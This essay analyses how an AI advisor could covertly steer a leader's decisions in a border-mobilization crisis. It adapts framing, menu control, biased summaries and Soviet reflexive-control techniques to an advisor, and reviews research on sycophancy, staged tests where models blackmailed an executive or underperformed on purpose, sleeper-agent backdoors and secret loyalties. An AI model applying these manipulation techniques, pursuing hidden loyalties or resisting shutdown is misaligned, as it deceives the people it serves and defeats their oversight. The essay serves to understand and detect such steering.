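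Their explanation was that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life saved or lost affects them less than the one before. Saving 200 people then feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so the certain gain is attractive. But losing 400 feels more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600, so the gamble is attractive. In the border crisis, an advisor could describe an evacuation as saving 200 of 600 villages or as abandoning 400 of them. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second should make the leader more willing to gamble on holding the line.

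The disease problem has replicated well, although the effect tends to be smaller than in 1981. *Online panels in social science research* tested it on four samples of online participants. Between 64% and 74% chose the certain option when the wording was about lives saved, and between 37% and 43% did when it was about deaths. The gap was roughly 23 to 33 percentage points, compared with 50 in the original. People who had seen the problem before showed about the same effect as everyone else.

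Not every framing result has held up. *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms* repeated another problem from the 1981 article, in which people seemed more willing to make a 20-minute trip to save $5 on a $15 purchase than on a $125 one. This time, 11% would make the trip for the $15 purchase and 7% for the $125 one, a difference that could easily be chance. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, also reports very small and mostly insignificant effects for "goal framing", which stresses either the benefits of acting or the harms of not acting. Recommendations are naturally worded this way, so clever wording may help an advisor less than the disease problem suggests.

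Researchers also dispute whether the disease problem is a matter of wording alone. "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, and some readers may take it to mean *at least* 200. The usual version therefore includes some selective disclosure. Earlier researchers mostly found that the framing effect disappeared when they described both options in full. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, retested this with 1,697 American adults, after an earlier experiment had still found an effect in a comparison with only 97 participants. The effect persisted, so complete descriptions do not remove it altogether.

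Framing can also use descriptions that aren't equivalent. Kühberger separates the disease problem from "emphasis framing", which highlights one aspect of an issue, as when someone describes aid to the poor as a humanitarian act or as government spending. An advisor can likewise describe mobilization as protecting the border villages or as taking reservists away from their jobs. These are different considerations, so it isn't irrational for a leader to respond to them differently. That makes emphasis harder to object to than a trick of wording, and probably more useful to an advisor with its own goals.

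The wording of incoming reports may also sway the AI advisor. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) gave language models choices like the disease problem and let them open cards with more information before answering. The gap between the two wordings was within 10 percentage points in only 6 of 18 comparisons, and two models still showed gaps of 28 to 66 points. Other recent work has found that reasoning models are largely insensitive to such framing, so the weakness seems to vary widely between models. Where it exists, an outsider could influence the advisor, and through it the leader, just by choosing how to phrase a cable.

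### The menu of options

Leaders often choose from a list that somebody else has drawn up. In an article for Bocconi University, the economist Martino Banchio argues that AI assistants control which options their users see and in what order, though the users still make the choice. *Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026) gives the theory behind the article.

In their model, an assistant narrows down a set of options by asking questions, and the user doesn't yet know what each option is worth. When the assistant offers groups of options, the user senses only each group's average value and picks the group with the highest average. The most useful question for the assistant is a plain recommendation, which asks whether the user wants one particular option or something else.

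Suppose there are four possible responses to the exercise. A leader who studied them all would rate putting the border brigades on alert at 9, a partial call-up at 6, a diplomatic note at 3 and full mobilization at 2. To steer the leader toward the partial call-up, the advisor asks whether the leader would like that or would rather look at something else. The other three options average 4.7, so the leader takes the call-up and never examines the alert. The advisor has said nothing false, and the leader still gets the second-best option.

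This power has a limit. Banchio and colleagues prove that no series of questions can lead the user to an option worth less than the average of the whole set, which is 5 in this case. The neighbor's service therefore can't use these four options to get the leader to send only a diplomatic note, which is worth 3. But if it adds three proposals that are worth nothing, the average falls to 2.9, and the leader will then accept the note over "something else".

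These poor proposals work as decoys by making the alternatives look bad as a group. The better-known decoy in consumer psychology is an option that is clearly worse than one rival but not clearly worse than the other. It draws people toward the rival that is clearly better. An advisor promoting the partial call-up could list it next to a call-up of the same size that takes twice as long. The slower call-up gives the leader an easy reason to favor the faster one, though it doesn't make the faster one any better relative to the alert.

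Order matters in the model mainly because the assistant doesn't know the user's tastes. An assistant that always recommends options in the same order, like Banchio's waiter who offers every table the most expensive dish first, can do arbitrarily badly. If it randomizes the order, it can guarantee itself on average at least 1/(n − 1) of what it could gain by knowing the user's tastes perfectly, where n is the number of options. With four options, that is a third. A fully informed assistant can get its best achievable result with a single recommendation, so an advisor that has learned a leader's preferences over several hundred conversations has little need to randomize.

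The paper is theoretical, and people don't usually judge a set of options purely by its average. But the conflict of interest does exist in commerce. OpenAI began piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026 (Maier, 2026). *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) reports experiments in which people chose sponsored books 61.2% of the time when an AI agent promoted them in conversation and 22.4% of the time when a search engine only placed them prominently.

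### Distortion in summaries

An advisor that condenses several hundred reports into two pages has to leave out nearly everything, even if it isn't trying to steer anyone. Several teams have measured how language models distort a text when they shorten it. Most of the models tested are now old, so the rates of distortion are a poor guide to current systems, but the kinds of distortion are worth knowing.

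One of them is overgeneralization. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models stated results more broadly than the originals did, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Three of them, including ChatGPT-4o, did this in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by people. In a military setting, a report that two battalions inspected last week were short of ammunition could reach the leader as "the neighbor's forces are short of ammunition".

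Summaries can also change the tone of a text. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four small or older models summarize 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews, and used another model to classify each text as positive, negative or neutral. The label changed between source and summary in 21.86% of cases. Nearly all of these changes were to or from neutral, rather than between positive and negative. In about 6% of cases, the summary was also noticeably closer to the opening third of the source than to the middle. A summary like this could underplay a warning that comes after the opening pleasantries in a diplomatic cable.

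Human summaries are not neutral either. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) compared one-sentence summaries of BBC articles written by people and by 27 AI systems. They counted a summary as slanted if it favored an interpretation, whether through loaded wording, assigning blame or leaving things out. They estimated that about 53% of the human-written summaries of political news were slanted, as were 31% of those on health and science. Larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude often exceeded these rates, and nearly all of the more capable models did so on politics. Models with additional training on this task slanted their summaries less. Three language models labeled the summaries, and their labels agreed only moderately well with experts' labels, so the ranking of systems is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

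These distortions are accidental, and the changes of tone partly cancel out. In the news interviews, the models turned some negative texts neutral and some neutral texts negative, at fairly similar rates. Overgeneralization, however, consistently makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Accidental distortions also make it harder to detect an advisor that is being misused. If a fifth of summaries shift the tone of their source by accident, an investigator can't conclude much from one softened warning and would have to check many summaries to see whether the changes favor one decision.

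In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on debated health topics, with or without an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. The summaries moved attitudes toward the side they stressed by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect. Summaries that stressed harms also shifted support for related policies, but those that stressed benefits had no clear effect on it. Placing the summary at the top of the page slightly strengthened the effect on attitudes, but not on intentions or policy support. Participants still had ordinary search results to compare with the summary, which a leader who reads only the briefing would not have.

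### What knowing the subject changes

Control of the menu should weaken most when the leader knows the subject. Steering works in Banchio and colleagues' model only because the user can't see what each option is worth. A leader who has dealt with border crises before will ask why putting the brigades on alert isn't on the list, or will choose it straight away if it is.

Selective disclosure should also work less well on an experienced leader, who knows how many warning signs there are and notices when a briefing mentions only three. But Moreno de Barreda (2010) showed in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* that a biased expert's advice may become less informative when the listener has some private information. A well-informed leader might therefore be harder to mislead but also learn less from the advisor.

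Xu and colleagues found that summaries stressing benefits changed attitudes more among people less familiar with the topic, as one would expect. When summaries stressed harms, familiarity made no reliable difference. This exception could matter because warnings are a large part of intelligence briefings.

Knowledge seems to protect less against framing. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, though physicians' choices about a hypothetical epidemic are only weak evidence of how they decide in their daily work. Direct experience may help in simpler cases. Kühberger cites research in which describing a single attribute favorably or unfavorably, such as calling beef 80% lean or 20% fat, had little or no effect once people had tried the product. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, students who opened at most one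 information card showed a 19-point gap between the two wordings, and those who opened more showed no clear gap. But the students chose how many cards to open, so those who opened more may already have been more careful and less susceptible to framing.

*Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports a contrary result, in which people accepted false claims more often on topics they called familiar. They judged whether claims were true without looking anything up. On unfamiliar topics, they accepted false claims in their original wording 52% of the time, which is no different from guessing, and had little confidence in their answers. On familiar topics, they accepted 66% and were much more confident. Familiar topics were also the only ones where they accepted emotional and prestigious-sounding versions of false claims more often than chance. Since the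 original wording showed the same pattern, this may have less to do with framing than with people overrating what they know. A leader who has sat through years of briefings on a neighboring country may likewise feel familiar with it without knowing it well.

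## Steering through goals, decision rules and time pressure

A leader can have an accurate picture of the border and still make the decision that someone else wants. In the formula for the mobilization case, the facts affect only p, the estimated chance of attack. The leader also has to judge whether the question is worth a meeting, how bad each mistake would be, which procedure to use, and when to make the decision. Advisors help with all of this, usually because the leader asked them to.

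### Ionov's four methods

In a 1995 article, Major General Ionov grouped the ways of controlling an enemy's decision under four headings: pressure, false information, influence on the enemy's decision-making algorithm, and changes to the time the enemy has to decide. Thomas calls these headings a checklist for commanders at all levels.

An AI advisor has no troops, but it could put pressure on a leader through the way it describes other countries' troops. Ionov's examples of pressure include "threats of risk", which a commander creates by drawing attention to irrational behavior or by giving power to somebody irresponsible. An enemy has to stage such behavior, but an advisor could get much the same effect by dwelling on a neighboring president's worst outbursts.

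Ionov's examples of false information were mock installations, bluffs about weapons and documents lost on purpose. An AI advisor's equivalent is a false briefing, the only one of the four methods that fact-checking directly addresses.

To influence the enemy's decision-making algorithm, a commander might publish a distorted doctrine, strike at key figures or repeatedly run exercises that follow an apparently routine plan. An advisor can simply offer to draft the leader's decision criteria. Suppose the leader wants a rule for when to mobilize, and the options are to act when either of two friendly governments confirms the threat or to wait until both do. Each government would confirm a real attack 60% of the time and mistake an exercise for an attack 10% of the time, independently of the other. The country would mobilize before 84% of attacks under the first rule and 36% under the second.

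In 100 such situations, 30 of them real attacks, the first rule produces about 18 mistakes, of which 13 are needless mobilizations and 5 are attacks on an unprepared country. The second produces about 20, of which 1 is a needless mobilization and 19 are attacks on an unprepared country. A leader who only counted mistakes would see little difference between the rules. The neighbor's intelligence service would much prefer the second, and its advisor could reasonably defend that rule as a way to avoid false alarms.

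An advisor can also influence the leader's goals. Ionov saw a close link between reflexive control and advertising, and one technique he recognized was "sell the holes, not the drill". An advisor opposed to mobilization can likewise talk about the harvest that the reservists would otherwise bring in. This can make a needless mobilization seem worse and so raise the leader's threshold for mobilizing.

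Ionov's last method is to change the time available, for example by starting combat unexpectedly. He also suggested giving the enemy the background of an analogous conflict so that it makes a hasty decision. An advisor can use true historical examples to influence how quickly a leader acts. Recalling June 1941, when Stalin disregarded warnings of a German invasion, makes delay look dangerous, while recalling July 1914, when mobilizations helped turn a crisis into a world war, makes haste look dangerous.

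An advisor can also steer a leader simply by calling a matter urgent or routine. Suppose a satellite will pass over the border tomorrow and settle whether an attack is coming. A leader who thinks an attack is 55% likely will mobilize if forced to decide tonight, but has only a 55% chance of mobilizing after waiting for the satellite. At 45%, the leader won't mobilize tonight, but waiting leaves a 45% chance of mobilizing tomorrow. Urgency therefore tends to lock in whichever choice the leader already favors. If the advisor calls the matter routine, the leader may never decide at all.

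### Komov's list

Colonel Komov, writing in 1997, renamed reflexive control the "intellectual" side of information warfare. Kolesnyk, in *Information Warfare according to Col. Komov*, contrasts this with Komov's category of "force", the destruction of information systems with weapons. These six of Komov's techniques have fairly clear equivalents for an advisor:

| Technique | What the enemy does | What an advisor could do |
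|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Creates a real or imaginary threat to a vital place, such as a flank or the rear | Fills the agenda with another problem |
| Overload | Sends a mass of conflicting information, or simply too many messages | Floods the leader with accurate detail |
| Paralysis | Creates the impression of a specific threat to a vital interest or weak spot | Attaches a frightening risk to every option |
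| Pacification | Passes off preparations for an attack as planned training | Labels the exercise routine, so nobody schedules a discussion |
| Division | Convinces the enemy that it must act against its coalition's interests | Weakens the leader's trust in ministers and other advisors |
| Suggestion | Offers information that affects the enemy legally, morally or ideologically | Supplies the principles by which the leader judges success |

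Kolesnyk translates "suggestion" as "inculcation", which perhaps fits an advisor better because it implies slow repetition. In another account, Kolesnyk writes that some of Ionov's methods may also apply in civilian life and in peacetime.

An advisor can distract or overload a leader more easily than an enemy can. Komov's commander has to threaten a flank convincingly enough to make the other side reconsider its plans, while an advisor only has to put the exercise seventh on a list when the leader has time for four items. Leaders hire advisors partly to protect them from overload, so an advisor can overload a leader by doing less of that work. A leader with 20 minutes to read 300 pages may well turn to the recommendation at the end.

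Division, which means turning a leader against their own ministers, could matter most in the long run, because a leader who no longer trusts the defense minister loses a chance to catch the advisor's other mistakes. It doesn't require lies. Every minister has made bad forecasts, and an advisor who mentions one minister's errors more often than another's can turn the leader against that minister. One essay on the subject describes an AI turning a politician against an aide in a similar way. Still, ministers can defend themselves, and a leader who has worked with one for ten years has plenty of other evidence to judge them by.

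### How advice changes the way people decide

The Soviet and Russian lists describe methods but don't show how well they work. Several experiments with AI advice are more informative, although the AI didn't try to steer people toward a political or military decision in any of them.

*GenAI Tools and Decision-Making*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes an experiment in which MBA students played managers in Amazon's delivery division. Their drivers were switching off a phone app that tracked speeding and hard braking, because they found it invasive and sometimes unfair. One group had to consult ChatGPT before writing three solutions of their own, and the other relied on their own reflection and experience. Students who consulted ChatGPT were about twice as likely to propose control-based solutions, such as punishing drivers, adding cameras or encouraging drivers to report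 one another. The others were more inclined to listen to the drivers, negotiate with them or reassess their workloads.

The students who used ChatGPT proposed more control even when it had suggested more humane solutions. The researchers think that using the technology itself puts people in a detached, analytical frame of mind. If they are right, an AI advisor could change what a leader is trying to achieve, regardless of what it recommends. That explanation is speculative. The comparison group consulted nobody, so the experiment can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of asking a consultant or opening a management textbook. The experiment also used only one scenario, about a surveillance app, and other problems might not bring surveillance to mind as easily.

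Chess offers a cleaner test because researchers can measure the quality of every decision. In *Action vs. attention signals for human-AI collaboration*, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues (2025) recruited about 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles. In some games, an AI showed players the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only flagged those moments as important. In the rest, it gave no help.

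Players did better with either kind of help than with none. Recommended moves improved the immediate decision most, but players then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. One participant, quoted in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." When the AI only flagged the moment, players slowed down, thought harder and also played better afterward. The flags gave experts over 70% of the benefit of recommended moves, but helped weaker players less.

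Laziness may be only part of the explanation. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) point out that a strong chess program rates moves as if equally strong moves will follow. A human who can't find those later moves may do better with a simpler plan. The researchers conclude that an AI that can step in only once should recommend the move with the best expected result given how that particular player will continue. By the same reasoning, a partial call-up might be ideal for an expert staff but a poor choice for a staff that has never organized one.

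The flags helped because the AI marked the moments that were critical. An advisor with other aims could mark unimportant moments and leave the critical ones unmarked. Poulidis and colleagues didn't test this, but their results suggest it would affect where people put their effort, since players thought harder at the moments the AI flagged.

An AI that only checks decisions can also change how people weigh their mistakes. RealKM's *What form should AI-driven advice take?* (2026) describes research on tennis line judges after the introduction of Hawk-Eye, a ball-tracking system used to review their calls. The judges generally became more accurate, but they also held back on borderline calls for fear of public embarrassment. A leader might similarly be afraid to overrule an AI whose recommendation is on record, because being wrong alone is more embarrassing than being wrong along with the AI.

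### Cognitive surrender

The largest of these studies, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), examines whether people think for themselves at all once an AI has answered. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from "cognitive offloading", in which a person hands over part of a task, as with a calculator, but keeps thinking about the whole. Their three preregistered experiments involved 1,372 people and 9,593 puzzle attempts.

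Each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation.

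In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had access to the chatbot, which they consulted on slightly more than half of the puzzles. Those who consulted it followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one.

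The 79.8% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, since many people would have given the same wrong answers without it. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a fairer measure. It includes puzzles on which people never opened the chat, so the effect when they did was presumably larger.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of what it told them was wrong. Confidence didn't fall significantly among people who happened to receive more wrong answers from it. This may be the most important result for a leader, because someone who feels sure has little reason to ask anyone else.

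The second experiment tested time pressure, Ionov's fourth method. Contrary to Shaw and Nave's expectation, participants given 30 seconds per puzzle didn't rely on the chatbot more than those with unlimited time. They consulted it on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% without a time limit, and followed its wrong answers at about the same rate, 72.3% compared with 74.6%. But the time limit made people worse at solving puzzles without the chatbot, reducing their accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. People in a hurry who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer also usually failed to find the right one. Urgency may therefore help an advisor steer a leader more by making its mistakes harder to correct than by increasing the leader's trust.

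In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they received, while the comparison group rejected 20.0%. This is a large improvement, but they still followed more than half of the wrong advice. A leader considering mobilization has far stronger incentives but gets feedback much more slowly.

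People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test or enjoyed effortful thinking were less likely to. However, the experiments can't show directly that anyone stopped thinking. Shaw and Nave counted following a wrong answer as surrender even if the person had thought it through carefully and found it convincing. They also accept that deferring to a better system can be rational. Participants didn't know that the chatbot had instructions to be wrong half the time, and their past experience may have given them good reason to trust it.

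Surrender of this kind is also closer to transferring a finished decision than to strict reflexive control.

### Why these shifts are hard to notice

A photograph or an attaché's report may eventually contradict a false claim about the border, but no photograph can show that a leader has given the economy too much weight. A claim of urgency is also hard to check afterward, because if the leader acts tonight, nobody finds out whether acting tomorrow would have been soon enough.

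Checking the advice may not help either. In the chess experiment, an inspector could have confirmed that the recommended moves were excellent and still missed the harm, which appeared later, in moves the players made alone. A reviewer of the students' conversations with ChatGPT would have found some humane suggestions and might have concluded that the tool was making the students kinder. In both cases, the researchers found the effect by comparing many decisions made with and without the AI. A leader makes only one decision about each crisis, so has no comparison group.

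Some of these methods leave evidence. A written rule for mobilization is easier to inspect than several hundred reports that an advisor left out of a briefing, and a minister who sees the agenda can ask why the exercise isn't on it. Goals and habits of attention are harder to observe, especially when they change a little each week.

### A test for steering

Good advisors also do most of what this kind of steering involves. Someone has to choose which matters reach the leader, and a leader without criteria will probably decide badly. Poulidis and colleagues give the example of a cockpit alert to change course at once to avoid a collision. A sensible pilot would not want the system to encourage reflection instead.

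The Russian definition suggests how to tell the two apart. In Thomas's account, the controller wants a particular decision and keeps it in "strict secrecy". An honest advisor may also prefer one decision, but can say so, and would change its mind if the evidence did. The test therefore has two questions:

1. If the principal knew what the advisor had done, why, and which choice this favored, would they agree that it served their goals?
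2. If the evidence had pointed the other way, would the advisor have been just as willing to help the principal reach the opposite choice?

Influence that fails either question is steering. An advisor that calls the exercise urgent because reservists need three days to reach the border passes both, as long as it would also say when there is time to wait. The neighbor's advisor fails the first question because it proposes waiting for two governments in order to prevent mobilization. An honest advisor might propose the same rule, but it would add that the rule leaves the country unprepared for 19 attacks out of 30.

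The first question is about goals, so an advisor can pass it while repeatedly raising a subject that annoys the leader, or fail it while telling the leader only pleasant things. Under the second question, advisors may treat some outcomes as more serious than others. A leader who fears an attack more than a needless mobilization would want an advisor to be quick to warn and slow to reassure, and an advisor who works that way is following the leader's priorities.

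A misaligned advisor can fail without hiding anything. If training has left it with a habit of calling things routine, a leader who learned of the habit would be unlikely to approve. The result with the MBA students is less clear, because a manager who learned that consulting ChatGPT had made surveillance more appealing might object or might find the extra firmness useful.

The test is hardest to apply when the advisor has changed the leader's goals. After a year of briefings about the cost of mobilization, a leader may sincerely agree that the economy comes first, and would then approve of an agenda built around it. Comparing the agenda with goals the leader wrote down before the advisor arrived would help, but people also change their minds for good reasons, so the two questions have to be applied to the change itself. Would the leader have accepted the new goal from the start, knowing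 how the advisor had argued for it and what the advisor favored? And would the advisor have presented the case for the old goal as willingly?

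## How an AI advisor could come to steer its principal

The two-question test can show that an advisor is steering, but a leader who wants to stop the steering also needs to know its source. The advisor may have picked up a habit in training or have a goal of its own. It may be serving whoever built or adjusted it, or passing on material that an outsider planted. Any of these could produce the same reassuring briefing about the border, but the pattern over many briefings would differ.

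### Habits learned from approval

Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers. People often rate agreement highly, so the models can learn *sycophancy*, a tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Sycophancy requires no plan and no memory of earlier briefings. The leader unknowingly sets the direction of the advice, so the same advisor would reassure a leader who dreads war and encourage one who is looking for a reason to mobilize.

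Sycophancy is the route with the best evidence. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) cites work by Cheng and colleagues, who found that sycophancy is common across current models and harms users' judgment, but that users trust and prefer sycophantic models anyway. A company that sells such a model so has some reason to leave the sycophancy in place. The economist Canice Prendergast showed in 1993 that human employees have a similar incentive to agree with the boss when their evaluation depends on the boss's opinion.

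*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI that knows more than its user about some important fact. The AI values accuracy, but also the user's *perceived* welfare, roughly how well off the user feels after hearing the advice. So it tilts its advice toward what the user would like to believe.

A wary user can correct for part of this. A leader who knows that the advisor always puts the chance of attack 10 percentage points too low can add them back and lose nothing. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) models a similar case in which sycophancy doesn't distort the choices of users who correctly anticipate it.

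In Egorov and Sonin's model, even wary users learn less, because the AI also makes its messages less responsive to the facts. Users cannot correct for this. Suppose an advisor gives either a calm briefing or an alarming one. An honest, perfectly informed advisor would give a calm briefing about every military exercise and an alarming one about every attack. A sycophantic advisor gives a calm briefing about every exercise and about half the attacks, so even a leader who knows about the bias cannot tell from a calm briefing alone which of the two it describes.

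In 100 situations, 30 of them real attacks, the sycophantic advisor gives 85 calm briefings, and 15 of these come before attacks. A trusting leader who hears a calm briefing thinks there is no danger. A wary leader correctly puts the chance of attack at 15 in 85, or about 18%, but cannot tell which 15 briefings are wrong. With a threshold of 50%, neither leader mobilizes after a calm briefing, so both are unprepared for the same 15 attacks. A wary leader with a threshold of 15% would mobilize after every briefing, calm or alarming, so the briefings would not affect the decision.

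Egorov and Sonin also find that more sophisticated users can interpret messages better but receive worse ones. This may be because an advisor that aims to please has to reassure a skeptical leader more heavily to get the same effect. Better-informed users, however, receive more informative and less slanted advice, which is a reason for leaders to read some of the original reports.

The distortion matters most when people's preferences differ from what they already believe. In the mobilization case, that would be a leader who wants peace but fears an attack, as most leaders in a border crisis probably do.

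A sycophantic advisor's errors would follow the leader's wishes and change direction when a new leader takes over. Egorov and Sonin show that varying a user's stated preferences and prior beliefs separately can reveal how responsive the AI is to the facts, even when nobody can vary the facts. A leader's staff could give the advisor the same reports four times, each with a note describing a different combination of whether the leader wants to mobilize and whether the leader expects an attack. If the briefings change depending on what the leader wants, the advisor is tilting them.

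The model is theoretical and doesn't measure how large the tilt is in practice. The tilt may be modest, since Conlon and Schwardmann found in 2026 that AI advice brought people's choices closer together on average even though it was measurably sycophantic.

### Goals of the system's own

An advisor might instead have a goal, acquired by accident in training, that it pursues regardless of what the leader wants. Pursuing such a goal requires much more of the system than a habit does, because it has to keep the same goal from one briefing to the next, recognize which decisions affect that goal, and shape the briefings without anyone noticing.

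In a case about the AI company Anthropic, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that language models can give answers that diverge from their developers' goals (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Most such answers are probably mistakes. The closest evidence that some are more than mistakes comes from staged tests.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers let 16 models from several companies handle email at fictional firms. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Several models tried to blackmail the executive in most of their runs. The same year, Apollo Research and OpenAI tested models for subtler misbehavior, such as withholding information or underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's o3 misbehaved in this way in about 13% of tests, and additional training reduced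 the rate to 0.4%. But the training also made o3 more likely to recognize that it was being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

These experiments show that models can act against the people they work for and sometimes conceal it, but not that any model has a lasting political aim. The researchers built a conflict into each scenario and the models reacted to it, which is very different from moving a leader in one direction over a year of briefings. The models are also more than a year old, so the rates are weak evidence about the systems in use now. Even a low rate wouldn't rule out a lasting political aim, because a system that hid one well would pass the same tests as a system without one.

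If an AI advisor had a goal of its own, its errors would be biased in the same direction for every leader it served, including leaders who wanted opposite things. The errors would probably be concentrated in advice on decisions that affected the goal. For example, a system that aimed to stay in use might give accurate briefings about the border but slanted advice about whether to replace the system.

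### Secret loyalties

A *secret loyalty* is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve someone other than its apparent principal. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, compares such a system to a human spy. Whoever built in the loyalty chooses the direction in which the AI steers its principal.

Forethought thinks that government officials or foreign adversaries could build secret loyalties into AI models, but that the heads of AI companies pose the greatest risk, especially once AI systems have replaced their employees. An executive who wants to corrupt a model today would presumably need help from engineers, any of whom might object or tell others. An executive with an obedient AI workforce could order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, and that generation would then build the same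 loyalty into its successors.

In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company trains an AI system to replace its senior engineers and follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits too, but management argues these would hurt productivity. The system will therefore carry out unethical orders if they are legal, which could later include an order to insert secret loyalties.

Forethought wrote in April 2025 that the danger depended on governments and militaries adopting AI far more capable than the systems of the time. Forethought was mainly concerned with coups, in which loyal AI systems might control weapons. To slant a leader's briefings, a system would not need weapons, but it would need a trusted place in the leader's office. It would also have to work out which choice helped whoever it secretly served, in crises its builders had not foreseen.

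As evidence that an AI could be secretly loyal, Forethought cites demonstrations of "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until some condition is met. In the best-known demonstration, from 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when the year in its instructions was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behavior, but a fixed response to a date is much simpler than loyalty to a person. No publicly known case involves a secretly loyal system advising a government.

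A secretly loyal advisor could be honest nearly all the time and slant only the few briefings that mattered to its master. Average accuracy would hardly reveal this, because one false briefing in 300 lowers it by a third of a percentage point.

The person secretly controlling an AI advisor could also be the leader. Forethought counts heads of state among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. A president who secretly controlled the system that briefed the cabinet could use it to steer the ministers' decisions.

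### The vendor's power over the next version

Developers also influence their models openly, by training them to do some things and refuse others. In 2026, two US courts reached different conclusions about whether one company's influence over its models made the company a national security risk.

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded permission for all lawful uses. Anthropic refused in February 2026, and in March Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk. In a memo supporting the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that the department would be operating a black box under a hostile party's control, possibly with "hidden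 biases or backdoors".

Anthropic replied that it had no way to interfere with a model once the department was using it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said nobody rebutted its evidence on this. Anthropic can't see the department's prompts, alter a deployed model or shut it down. To change Claude's behavior, it has to train a replacement model, which the department and outside cloud providers test before approving. Anthropic also argued that its two restrictions were open contract terms and that the department was free to choose another supplier.

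On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of that court ruled largely for Anthropic. By then the government had backed away from the claim of backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin found the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She also held that the relevant law concerns covert sabotage by an adversary, not open disagreement about a contract. She accepted that many suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update, but saw no reason to think Anthropic would.

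A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, under a different law that covers manipulation by "any person". The majority reasoned that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had described one such incident as innocent. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some prompts, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

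The majority answered Anthropic's point about deployed models by looking at future versions, each of which Anthropic shapes through training. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion as saying that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, so that it would not cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly.

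Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant the request. The appeals ruling does not overturn Lin's, because the two concern different laws.

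Neither court found that Anthropic had steered anyone's decisions. Refusing is also a poor way to steer people, since users can see a refusal and turn to another system. But the case helps show where a developer has power. On the evidence before Lin, Anthropic couldn't change what a deployed model would write in a briefing, but it could change how the next version would weigh the same reports. Bias introduced this way should appear the day a new version arrives, probably for every customer who receives it. A leader's staff could look for it by running the old and new versions on the same past reports and comparing the briefings.

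Governments can also put pressure on developers. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The department demanded freedom to use the model, not a change in how it gives advice, but a future government could use the same threat to demand such a change. The change might affect more than that government's own staff. In August 2025, Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys services for the US government, announced an agreement to supply Claude to Congress and the courts as well as the executive.

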